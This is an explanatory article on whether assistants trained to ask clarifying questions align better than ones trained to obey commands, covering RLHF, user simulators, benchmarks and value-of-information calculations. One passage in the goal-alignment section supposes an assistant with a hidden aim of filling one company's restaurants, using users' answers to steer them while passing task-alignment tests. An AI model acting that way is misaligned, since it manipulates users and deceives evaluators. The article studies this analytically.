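# Training AI systems to ask or to obey: whether clarifying questions give better alignment than direct commands

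## Commands, questions, and what "better alignment" means here

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People give AI assistants built on such models requests in ordinary language. A developer can train an assistant to do what each request explicitly states, which is called *instruction following*, or to ask the user a *clarifying question* before acting. Most assistant training rewards instruction following. Researchers call the effort to make AI systems do what people want "alignment". Which habit brings an assistant closer to what people want depends on how much the questions burden the user, how good the assistant's guesses are when it doesn't ask, and what one means by alignment.

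Suppose a user types "Book dinner for six on Friday" to an assistant that can search restaurants and make reservations. The user doesn't mention the hour, the price or that one guest is vegetarian. This is an *underspecified request*, meaning that it omits something the result depends on and so can be read in several ways. The assistant can execute it literally and book the first free table for six, which may be at a steakhouse at five o'clock. It can guess from earlier bookings that a mid-priced Italian place at half past seven will do. Or it can ask whether anyone has dietary restrictions and book after the reply. A right guess saves the user a minute, but the user may not discover a wrong one until the party sits down. Asking requires a reply every time, even when the guess would have been right.

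Executing a command literally and guessing what the user wants are more similar than they seem, because an assistant told to book a table has to pick a restaurant either way. The difference is that an assistant that guesses uses evidence about the user to choose, instead of taking the first option.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, used a similar division for research agents, programs that search the web over many steps and write a report with citations. The agents sometimes stopped to ask, sometimes stated an assumption and went on, and sometimes answered with no sign of having noticed a gap. This last response was the most common in all three agents tested. The study also used two weeks of conversation logs from three junior researchers to examine what people leave out. These users reworded 203 queries after seeing an answer, and in 176 of them they added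 information missing from the first version. The first version lacked the scope of the question in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. The sample is very small, and the logs cover only conversations in which the user tried again, so the figures describe what users leave out when a request is incomplete, not how often requests in general are incomplete.

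### An older debate about interfaces

The choice is older than language models. In the 1990s, human–computer interaction researchers disagreed about whether to focus on better tools for "direct manipulation", where the user performs each step by hand, or on software agents that sense what the user is doing and act by themselves. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed combining the two and set out twelve principles for doing so. Several of them still frame the problem. Software should consider its uncertainty about the user's goals and use dialogue to resolve the uncertainties that matter, while taking into account the disruption of bothering the user needlessly. It should make wrong guesses easy to reject. When the goal is unclear, it should do less correctly rather than attempt more and get it wrong.

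Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook email program. It used the text of each message to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it waited, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. If it could not determine a day and time, it displayed the whole week.

The rule behind this behaviour is a comparison of expected utilities. Write *p* for the probability that the user has the goal. Each option has one value if the goal is there and another if it is not, and its expected utility is

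*p* × (value if the user has the goal) + (1 − *p*) × (value if not).

In an invented example, acting is worth 1 when the action is wanted and 0 when it is unwanted, asking is worth 0.8 and 0.6, and waiting is worth 0.2 and 0.8. If *p* is the probability that the action is wanted, the expected utilities are *p* for acting, 0.6 + 0.2*p* for asking and 0.8 − 0.6*p* for waiting. Waiting is best when *p* is below 0.25, acting is best when it is above 0.75, and asking is best in between. If interruptions become more annoying, so that both values of asking drop by 0.2, asking is never better than both acting and waiting.

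LookOut only had to judge whether its user had one particular goal, while a present-day assistant faces an open-ended range of possible goals. The assistant can also seldom wait, because its user has already issued a command. The comparison between acting and asking still applies, usually under the name *value of information*, which is how much better the expected result is with the answer to a question than without it.

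### How training produces either habit

After its first training on text, a language model can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers address this with *instruction tuning*, in which they collect requests with good responses and train the model to respond similarly. Many then apply *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare answers to the same request, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model then gives the assistant's answers a numerical score, called the *reward*, and training makes behaviour that earned a higher reward more likely. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

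None of these methods inherently favours obeying over asking, since a clarifying question could be the better of a pair of replies. In practice, developers mostly reward single replies, and a question looks like a delay next to a finished answer. To judge a question fairly, the training process has to include the conversation that follows, so someone has to answer the question.

People are too slow and expensive for the number of conversations needed, so researchers use a *user simulator*, a second language model that plays the user. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026), the simulator has the complete task, which the assistant cannot see. It may open with "I need something to keep him busy" when the task is to buy a particular toy excavator, and it reveals more only in response to the assistant's messages. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under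 Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) instructs its simulator never to volunteer a detail the assistant has not asked about. Microsoft's *CollabLLM* training method simulates several continuations of the conversation from each candidate reply and averages their scores, so a question's score depends on how the conversation ends.

Simulators are built on the assumption that a complete, fixed specification lies behind the user's vague opening request and that the right questions will bring it out. But a person planning a dinner may not know what they want until someone asks.

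### Two places where a question can enter

Before an assistant has any users, its developer can ask people how it should behave and use their answers in making training data or the rules that guide it. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of a series of contentious prompts and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared these rankings with those of a model applying its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two agreed about 80% of the time, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they disagreed. Because a ranking does not show the reasons behind it, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) drew on a further exercise in which the same participants rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own.

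A language model can also ask the questions. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes a process in which a language model interviews people about their values in particular situations to set a target for later training. Anthropic used an AI to interview almost 81,000 people and says that what it learned helps shape how it builds its model Claude.

The other place is the conversation itself, where the finished model questions its own user. Most research on clarifying questions concerns this kind.

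The two kinds of questioning provide different information. A survey can settle whether assistants should stay neutral on a political question by default, but it can't show that one of Friday's guests is vegetarian. The assistant can learn that from the user, whose answer ordinarily changes only that one booking, not the model's general behaviour. Neither kind of questioning requires the other. A developer could consult thousands of people and then build an assistant that never asks anything, or consult nobody and build one that asks constantly.

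### Task alignment and goal alignment

Experiments on clarifying questions mostly measure *task alignment*, which is whether the model identifies and does what a particular user wants done. Dai and colleagues separate it from task capability, the ability to carry out a task once someone has stated it in full. Their shopping test shows a large gap between the two. On the original benchmark, where the request was fully stated, 14 models scored between 81% and 88%. When the simulated user began with a vague request, the same models ranked the intended product first out of 15 at the end of the conversation only 22% of the time on average. Choosing at random would succeed about 7% of the time.

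The meaning of "alignment" varies. *No More, No Less* (2026), which concerns agents that work through the command line, defines task alignment as picking up necessary information from the environment when the instruction omits it, and ignoring stray directives unrelated to the user's goal. An agent could score perfectly on that measure without asking any questions.

*Goal alignment* means that the system itself pursues what people want it to pursue. A system can have goal alignment without task alignment, or task alignment without goal alignment. An assistant that pursues only its user's satisfaction may still book the steakhouse because it misread the request. Another assistant, whose training left it with the aim of filling one company's restaurants, could ask excellent questions about diet and budget, then use the answers to pick whichever of that company's restaurants the user would most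 readily accept. If that restaurant happened to suit the user, the assistant would get full marks on a test of task alignment.

Results on task alignment therefore do not settle goal alignment. The tests check whether the outcome matches a specification hidden from the model, in settings where a match also earns a good score. A system that pursues the user's ends and one that pursues good scores would behave alike there, and both would learn to ask when asking improves the score. The claim that a habit of asking protects people from a system with wrong goals rests on separate, mostly theoretical arguments, and a high score for recovering shopping preferences is not evidence for it.

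### What a fair comparison requires

To find out whether asking leads to better task alignment than obeying, one would run the same model on the same tasks under four conditions: literal execution of the short request, a best guess at its meaning, a clarifying question that gets a real answer, and a full specification from the start. The full specification shows what the model can do when it has all the information, and if the model still fails, a clarifying question would not have helped. The best guess matters just as much because it requires no extra effort from the user at the outset. An experiment that compares asking only with literal execution will overstate the benefit of asking.

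Each condition needs two scores, one for the result and one for the burden on the user. The burden includes time spent answering questions, writing a full specification, and redoing a booking that came out wrong. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) combines both scores into one quantity to minimise, α*C* + β*A*. *C* is the effort of producing the specification (measured, for instance, by the number of words typed), *A* is the disagreement between the model's predictions and the user's own choices, and α and β set how much each counts. The paper's experiments avoid choosing the weights by comparing methods with the participant's time fixed at five minutes.

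Several recent experiments have used parts of this design. Wen and colleagues ran the same agents on complete and incomplete versions of each query and scored both against the complete one, but did not measure how much a reply to an agent's question would have helped. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 48 computer tasks, each with one fully specified version and six incomplete ones, and did 20,160 runs across five models and four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools). Agents that asked for clarification also received no answer, so the researchers gave those runs the same system's average outcome on the fully specified task. This optimistically assumes that the user's reply would supply everything missing and that the agent would then work as if it had known it from the start.

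Pranav M R and colleagues come closest to comparing guessing with asking. They hid details from descriptions of images and tested a model, before and after training, with no questions allowed and with one question allowed per hidden detail. When the model could question a patient simulated user, it recovered 28% of the details before training and 78% after. When it had to guess, it recovered 15% before training and 14% after. The guessing condition was needed to show that training had improved the model's questions but not its guesses.

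In a follow-up with 76 people, both versions asked questions, so the study compares better questions with worse ones but not with an assistant that asked none. It does show that the burden on users is hard to measure. With the trained version, people answered fewer questions per round (an average of 2.8, compared with 4.9) and finished sooner, but the exchanges contained more words.

### The opening case for each side

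A command is quick because the user writes one message and turns to something else. It is also predictable, since users of an assistant that sticks to the wording learn what a given wording will produce. Anyone, including an automatic grader, can check the result against the command. Questions are also limited because an assistant can ask only about gaps it notices. In tests by Huang and colleagues, leaving rules and restrictions vague or unstated barely affected whether agents finished the work, but compliance with those rules fell by 73 percentage points. They estimate that answering the questions agents did ask would have left most of the violations in place. A user who writes the restriction into the command does not have to rely on the agent to notice that it is missing.

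Clarifying questions can help because people do not notice what they leave out of a command. Li and colleagues give the example of someone who says they enjoy reading about tennis. The sentence seems complete to the person who wrote it, but it doesn't show whether they follow the professional circuit or want a better serve. The resulting error can also be hard to spot. When Wen and colleagues removed the scope of a query or blurred a technical term, the agents' reports generally met the original need less well, but the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. A report can therefore be well sourced and still answer a neighbouring question, and checking it against the command will not reveal the error, because the command omits the detail that distinguishes that question from the intended one.

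## Why training on commands produces models that guess

### How ratings of single replies reward a guess

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's 2022 paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the method behind most later assistants. OpenAI started with GPT-3, a language model whose output was often useless to the person asking. It collected prompts from customers and hired labellers, and the labellers wrote good responses for GPT-3 to imitate. Labellers then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

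Write *r*(A) and *r*(B) for the reward model's scores of two replies to the same request. Training adjusts the scores until they predict how often raters choose A over B, usually by the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

If raters choose A half the time, the two scores are equal. If they choose A 70% of the time, A's score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model receives a request and writes one reply, the reward model scores that reply, and the episode ends. If the reply is a question, nobody answers it, so the score doesn't include the better result that an answer would have made possible.

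Suppose a rater compares two replies to "Book dinner for six on Friday". One reports a table at an Italian restaurant at half past seven, and the other asks about diets and budget. The rater did not write the request and is not hosting the dinner, so nothing in the first reply looks wrong, while the second leaves the task undone. Even a careful rater could easily prefer the booking. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it attributed the model's wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that the model would ideally ask about an ambiguous query, but that current models "usually guess what the user intended". A clarifying question is usually short and answers nothing, so a preference for answers that look complete would produce both faults, though OpenAI did not connect them.

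Training can also turn a mild preference among raters into a near-absolute habit. RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood before this stage, with a number β setting how strong the penalty is. If training reaches its optimum, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

(old probability) × exp(*r* / β).

In an invented example, a model has only two possible replies to a request. Before training, it asks a question 20% of the time and gives a finished answer 80% of the time, and 70% of raters prefer the answer. With β at 0.5, the trained model asks about 4% of the time. With β at 0.25, it asks less than 1% of the time, although 30% of raters preferred the question. DPO aims at the same optimum, so the same arithmetic applies. If most raters preferred questions, training would instead produce a model that asks incessantly.

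Later datasets still rate one reply at a time. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which drew on more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, the examples can contain several turns of conversation, but raters judged only the assistant's last one. Each example had three to five raters. Examples with large disagreements were left out of reward-model training, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. Raters are also likely to disagree when they read a request in different ways, so this filter may remove some of the cases where a clarifying question would help most. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), which instead labels a question by whether the conversation ends in the answer the user expected, notes that earlier datasets reduced several raters' judgments to one majority label. For an underspecified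 request, that label favours the answer that fits the most common reading. These problems would arise even if ratings expressed what people really prefer.

### How rarely models check what was meant

People in conversation constantly check that they have understood each other. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured how often language models do the same. They counted three kinds of checking: clarifying questions ("did you mean...?"), follow-up questions that ask for more on a topic, and acknowledgements such as "I see". They used 300 conversations between people, taken equally from emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then classified the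 human and machine versions.

GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. That figure averages the drops for the three kinds of act, so acknowledgements count for a third of it. People rarely asked clarifying questions either. Teachers did so in 3.8% of their turns, compared with 0.6% for GPT-3.5. Supporters did so in about 3% of turns, and GPT-3.5 never did in that role.

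A model could ask as often as people do but at the wrong moments, so the researchers also measured agreement with Cohen's κ, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For clarifying questions, κ between GPT-3.5 and the human experts averaged 0.002. On the emotional-support conversations, κ between people averaged roughly 0.38 across the three kinds of checking.

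To look for the cause, the researchers trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, in the usual two stages, first to imitate example responses and then with direct preference optimization (DPO). They tested ten saved versions from each stage. The first stage made no detectable difference to how closely the model's checking matched people's. During DPO, the match got worse as training went on, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 for the three kinds of checking. They also tested versions of another open model, Llama 7B, that other researchers had trained on human ratings. After DPO, that model checked 12% less often, and its agreement with people fell by 43%.

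Preferred replies were also less likely than rejected ones to contain a question in UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used for Mistral (13.8% versus 18.4%). A language model, not people, rated the replies. These figures count every question, including polite ones such as "Would you like to know more?", so they do not isolate clarifying questions.

These experiments only partly support the single-reply account. In Mistral, DPO worsened the timing of clarifying questions but did not make them rarer. They made up 0.5% of turns before DPO and 0.9% after, a difference well within the margin of error, while the figure for people was 3%. The shortage therefore predates preference training. The example responses are a plausible source, since only about 12% of the conversations in that dataset contained any question from the assistant. Emotional support is also an unusual test case, because a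 person in distress expects questions that someone booking a table may not.

Telling the model to ask did not fix the problem. When Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to clarify and follow up where necessary, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of turns, up from 11% and well above the supporters' 28%. Its agreement with the supporters on when to ask clarifying questions dropped slightly below chance.

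*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognise a query as ambiguous when asked to judge it, yet by default answer as if it were complete. Their guessing therefore does not seem to come from an inability to detect ambiguity. The paper attributes it to reward signals and proposes training that rewards models for revealing the ambiguity. The gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The models' recognition was also shallow in places. Giving a model retrieved documents improved its answers but hardly helped it judge whether a question was ambiguous, and sometimes made it less likely to flag ambiguity.

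### Recovering the intended task

The largest measurement of how much this hurts performance in more recent models comes from Dai and colleagues, whose 22% average on shopping was mentioned earlier. They treat the conversation as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical model of acting when the true state is hidden and only clues to it are visible. Here the hidden state is the task plus the user's current idea of it, and the clues are the messages. On each of up to 15 turns, the assistant writes a message and either continues the conversation or commits to carrying out the task. The simulated user's idea of the task becomes more specific as the conversation draws out details.

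After every turn, the researchers asked the model in a separate thread to rank 15 candidate tasks, only one of which was real. Besides shopping, the study covered professional work from the GDPVal benchmark (such as drafting a letter of intent for a property purchase) and command-line jobs from Terminal-Bench. In shopping, the 14 false candidates were real products from the same Amazon search. In the other two domains, a language model created them by changing details of the real task, such as the price, the deposit or the number of training steps. The table shows the share of conversations in which the model ranked the right task first when it committed, averaged over 14 models, for first requests at three levels of detail.

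| Task type | Vague request | Moderate | Concrete | Best model, vague request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 22.0% | 24.3% | 27.9% | Qwen3.5-35B, 53.9% |
| Professional work | 27.6% | 38.7% | 88.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 40.0% |
| Command-line jobs | 32.2% | 41.5% | 78.1% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 61.2% |

The models had instructions to always clarify unclear messages instead of making assumptions, and to keep asking short questions until they were confident. Yet in the two work domains, a more concrete first message helped far more than the conversation that followed a vague one, which is evidence for the value of a well-specified command. In shopping, even a concrete request rarely distinguished the product from nearly identical ones, so the assistant still had to find out the remaining details.

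Models differed greatly in how long they talked before acting. With vague requests, GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions acted after 1.2 to 2.4 turns on average, the Gemini and Claude models after about four to six, and the small Qwen3.5-9B after 6.4 to 8.5. The order of the models was almost the same in all three domains but less stable across set-ups. In a separate check with 25 people per model describing products they had bought, GPT-5.4 took about 12 turns.

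Longer conversations did not always produce better results. Qwen3.5-9B identified the right product in 15.8% of its long shopping conversations, and GPT-5.4 in 12.9% of its very short ones. Normalised entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its belief over the 15 candidates. It is 1 when all candidates seem equally likely and 0 when the model is certain of one. GPT-5.4's entropy hardly changed during its shopping conversations. Qwen3.5-9B's fell by 0.29, but much of that added certainty was in the wrong product.

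### Poor questions or poor inference?

A model can fail this test by gathering too little information or by drawing the wrong conclusion from what it has. Dai and colleagues separated these explanations by having 50 people take the assistant's place in shopping conversations that began with a concrete request. The people put the right product first in 48.0% of cases. The best model on the same products, GLM-5.1, did so in 36.9%, and the median model in about 25%.

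The researchers then gave the models transcripts of conversations that people had conducted and asked them to pick the product. The median model's success rate rose to 49.5%, and eight of the 14 models did better than the people who had asked the questions. Since the models did about as well as people when they worked from people's conversations, most of the gap must arise during the conversation rather than from weak inference. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from cleverer questions and how much from not stopping early. Better inference might still help with the roughly half of cases that remained unsolved.

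The human comparison was small, covering only five products, and the results varied widely between them. People identified the right antacid in two-thirds of conversations, while no model reached 40%. On dog treats, half the models were right every time, while people were right only two-thirds of the time. People's overall lead over GLM-5.1 was 11 points, but the two scores have standard errors of about 7 and 6 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Their lead over the median model is much less likely to be.

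People also came last on the study's combined score, which rewards ranking the right product high and subtracts a little for each turn. They averaged 0.64, while the models ranged from 0.70 to 1.10. The penalty for turns is at most 0.3 per conversation, too little to explain the gap with the best models. People put the right product first more often, but when they missed, they tended to rank it lower than the models did. Whether people "outperform" the models therefore depends on whether a near miss has any value, and it may have none for a shopper who wants one particular mug.

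### Training on whole conversations

If scoring single replies teaches models to guess, scoring whole conversations should help. Dai and colleagues tried this by training two versions of Qwen3.5-9B. One learned to imitate 500 successful transcripts. The other was trained with reinforcement learning. It held eight conversations for each opening request and received a score at the end of each, based on how high it ranked the true product. It lost points if it reached 15 turns without committing to an answer.

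On about 300 held-out vague requests, the untrained model identified the right product 15.2% of the time. Imitation raised this to 19.6% and reinforcement learning to 23.6%. Confidence changed much more. The researchers called a model *confidently wrong* when it put the wrong product first with below-median entropy. Reinforcement learning reduced these cases from 53.0% of conversations to 18.8%, mostly because the model became uncertain rather than correct. Cases in which it was wrong but uncertain rose from 32.0% to 57.5%.

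That gain is less useful to a shopper than it looks. The model's uncertainty appears in the separate ranking, but in the conversation it still committed to a choice, so the shopper may never learn that it was unsure. Training would have to make the model ask another question when it is unsure, but the trained model took slightly fewer turns than before (7.9 against 8.9). On the five products from the human comparison, it reached 27.5%, still far below people's 48%. The experiment tested one small model, and only on shopping, so it may be a poor guide to how the same training would affect a larger model.

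### How far the results carry over to newer models

Dai and colleagues ran every model with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, which gave the models little or no chance to work out what they didn't know before replying. They would probably have scored higher with more reasoning, but the study doesn't show by how much. The absolute percentages also depend on the simulated user. When the researchers removed the mechanism that makes the simulated user's wishes take shape gradually, all three assistants they retested scored better. With that mechanism in place, assistants did about equally well with simulated users and real ones (42.0% and 40.9%), but only for people who already knew what product they meant. Developers have since replaced the leading models in the study.

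*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, November 2026) provides slightly more recent evidence. It tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on ambiguous factual questions, database queries and requests for charts. For example, a request for the "senior" staff in a table might concern age, rank or length of service. A simulated user corrected any wrong assumption and answered any relevant question. When given no hint that a request was ambiguous, both models usually answered immediately and made between 0.8 and 1.2 wrong assumptions per conversation. Each request had only 1.2 to 1.6 hidden preferences on average, so the models got most of them wrong.

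However, the design puts guessing at a disadvantage. The researchers created a separate conversation for each possible reading of a request and gave all readings equal weight. The 1,142 factual questions had 3,649 readings in total, so a model that always gave the same answer to a question could be right first time in at most 31% of those conversations. In ordinary use, one reading is often far more common than the others, so a guess succeeds more often.

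When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask when it detected ambiguity, its wrong assumptions on factual questions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But conversations grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2, and the model repeated itself or asked about something already settled 1.8 times per conversation. Final accuracy fell from 63% to 60%. The instruction worked better on chart tasks, where wrong assumptions fell from 1.16 to 0.73 and conversations lengthened only slightly. Shaikh and colleagues had found the same pattern in GPT-3.5, where an instruction to ask produced more questions but didn't teach the model which ones to ask.

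Models do better in some tests. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that penalizes models for unnecessary turns as well as for choosing the wrong meaning, GPT 4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored well with low penalties. Other models identified the right meaning fairly often but lost most of the credit because their questions were wasteful or badly grounded. Ordinary training evidently does not rule out efficient questioning, at least in a setting built around it.

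### Vague requests in ordinary use

Every experiment so far began with a request that researchers had made or chosen for its ambiguity. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked at how often the problem arises unprompted, using 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai website, sampled over two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect privacy, the Stanford researchers never saw the conversations. Anthropic ran an automated tool that labelled each one using the researchers' definitions and returned only grouped results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* says the researchers were free to publish findings inconvenient to the company.

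Most people opened with loose requests. The most common specificity rating was 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, meaning the request gave a general direction and some context but little precision. Requests became more specific as the stakes rose, but those for the most serious tasks were only about a fifth more specific than those for the most trivial.

The study found "friction", meaning anything that slowed the user's progress towards a goal, in 49.7% of conversations. In 42.0% of the conversations with friction (about 21% of all conversations), the user left something out and the model then misread the request. An incomplete request alone accounted for another 18.8% (about 9% of all conversations), and faults on the model's side alone, mostly limits on what it could do, accounted for 38.6%. Incomplete requests therefore played a part in about 30% of all conversations.

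Those shares do not measure how often guessing fails, because the study doesn't report how many vague requests the model read correctly. Friction also includes drawn-out clarification, so some of it may have come from an assistant that asked too much. An error that nobody noticed would leave little trace in the conversation and could easily go uncounted. The researchers also checked the labels only roughly. They refined their instructions for each label on ten conversations from a different public dataset until the labelling model agreed with them on all ten, but they could not verify any labels on the Claude.ai conversations.

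When friction occurred, users generally did the clarifying. In about half of these conversations, they repaired the problem directly by correcting the output or adding missing information, and 61.8% of those repairs led to a useful result. Rephrasing the request worked less well. In a chat, correcting a wrong guess may take the user no more effort than answering a question first would have. The sample leaves out Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products for longer tasks, where an assistant can do a lot of work based on a misunderstanding before the user sees any of it.

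## Deciding when a question is worth its cost

A clarifying question is worth asking if it is expected to prevent a loss bigger than the trouble of answering it. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to calculate this value of information for people choosing whether to run an experiment before making a decision. Researchers now apply the same formula to AI assistants.

### What an answer is worth

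Let *a* be something the assistant could do, such as booking a particular restaurant, and *U*(*a*) how good the result would be for the user. The assistant doesn't know which reading of the request is right, so, like Horvitz's LookOut, it works with an expected value, written E[*U*(*a*)]. If *y* is a possible answer to a question and P(*y*) is the chance of hearing it, the question is worth

Σ P(*y*) × max E[*U*(*a*) | *y*] − max E[*U*(*a*)],

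where the sum runs over the possible answers and "max" picks the action with the highest expected value. The term after the minus sign is the best expected result without asking. The term before it is the best expected result once the assistant has heard the answer and revised its probabilities. The assistant should ask if the difference exceeds *c*, the cost of asking, which covers the user's time and attention and any delay.

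An answer has value only if it could change what the assistant does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that an answer has no positive value if it leaves beliefs, permissions and the value of later actions unchanged. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

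Suppose a user writes "Book our usual Italian place" and two restaurants fit, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Booking the right one is worth 10 and booking the wrong one is worth 0. Booking the more likely restaurant without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the assistant asks first and the answer always identifies the right restaurant, the value rises to 10, so asking is better if its drawbacks amount to less than 3.

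An answer can also mislead if the user misreads the question or the assistant misreads the reply. If the answer points to the right restaurant 90% of the time, following it yields an average of 9 points, 2 more than guessing. At 70%, it yields 7, the same as guessing, so the question is worth nothing. *CAPTURE* (2026), which concerns personalised agents, proves that an agent choosing between two options should ask if its best guess's chance of being wrong exceeds the answer's error rate by more than the cost of asking, measured as a fraction of the loss from a wrong action. In the restaurant example, the difference is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which is 2 points when the loss is 10.

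Now suppose the restaurants take a deposit, so the wrong booking costs the user 40, and booking nothing is worth 0. Guessing has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the best option without asking is to book nothing. A perfectly answered question is therefore worth 10 − 0 = 10.

| How often the answer is right | Question's value if a wrong booking is worth 0 | Question's value if a wrong booking is worth −40 |
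|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 10 |
| 90% | 2 | 5.1 |
| 70% | 0 | 1.3 |

With the deposit, even an answer that is only 70% reliable has some value. If it names the likelier restaurant, that restaurant's probability rises to about 0.84, just high enough to justify the risk of booking. If it names the other, the two become equally likely and the assistant books nothing. The assistant starts out equally unsure in both columns, so a rule such as "ask when less than 80% sure" can't suit both.

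People's behaviour roughly fits this account. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) asked 125 people to choose a reply to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" When the list of drinks was long, people were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if they had no idea whether it was a cocktail or a soft drink. When the list was short, they tended to recite all of it. In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask before carrying out an instruction. Any doubt about its meaning raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100, but more doubt didn't raise it further. Higher stakes, such as the risk of breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only 4 or 5 points. But the situations were imaginary, and mistakes had no consequences for the participants.

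### Running the calculation with a language model

An assistant has to estimate the numbers that were given in the restaurant example. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probability of each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, the model predicted the possible answers and updated its probabilities as if it had received each one. A program then applied the formula, subtracted the cost and asked the best question, or acted if no question was worth its cost. The tasks included guessing an animal (worth 1), diagnosing a disease (worth 10), choosing flights and shopping.

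The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task, model and question cost. The alternatives were to ask a fixed number of questions or to ask until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, and the researchers had tuned both to each combination. On the animal and disease tasks with Gemini, the best confidence threshold dropped from 90% to 50% as the cost per question rose, so a developer would have to adjust the threshold as that cost changed.

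On the same tasks, a higher penalty for asking made the method worse than never asking. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. An assistant with accurate probabilities would not lose by asking on average, since it would ask only when the expected gain exceeded the penalty, so Gemini probably overestimated what its questions would achieve. The researchers also supplied the candidate questions, the possible actions and their values, all of which an ordinary assistant would have to work out for itself.

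*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) had less success with a related method, tested on three GPT models. Its rule allowed a question if the answer was expected to make the most likely interpretation sufficiently more probable. Assistants with a fixed budget of interruptions earned 3.0 to 4.2 more points of reward than those using the rule, at equal expected cost. Among approved questions, the rank correlation between estimated value and the value assigned by a separate judge was 0.00, so the estimates did not help identify the good questions. However, the rule measured only how much more certain the assistant would become, not how much better the result would be. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against that shortcut than against the formula.

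### Estimating what the model doesn't know

Developers have to estimate a language model's uncertainty, because the model doesn't come with a list of possible readings and their odds. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, sorts the methods into four families. Developers can read the probabilities the model gives to the words it produces, though many commercial services don't reveal them. They can sample several answers and measure how much the answers differ, which multiplies the computation needed. They can train a separate program to predict errors from the model's internal activity, which requires access to the model and labelled examples. Or they can ask the model how sure it is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated than word probabilities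 in models trained to follow instructions.

A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% sure. In the restaurant example without a deposit, an overconfident model that is 95% sure will value the question at 0.5 instead of 3, so it won't ask even if asking costs only 1. This is *under-asking*. A model that thinks the restaurants are equally likely will value the question at 5 and will ask even at a cost of 4, which is *over-asking*.

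Models commonly ask too many questions or too few. *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-OSS-20B asked too often when given only the conversation, while GPT-4o and the smaller Granite models asked too rarely. An agent can also make both errors on the same job. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), an agent that turned engineering briefs into specifications for design software asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. When it was allowed to ask only about values it had labelled as assumptions, the needless questions stopped, but three specifications that had been right came out wrong because the agent didn't ask about its own assumptions.

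Low confidence also doesn't show whether the request is vague or the task is hard, and the user can usually help only with vagueness. Matsnev therefore had models rate separately how incomplete the request was and how confident they were in their next action. The models had to ask a clarifying question if they rated incompleteness at 0.5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of the test requests had a detail removed, as in "put a mug somewhere". In most comparisons, models identified incomplete requests better with separate ratings than with a single confidence score.

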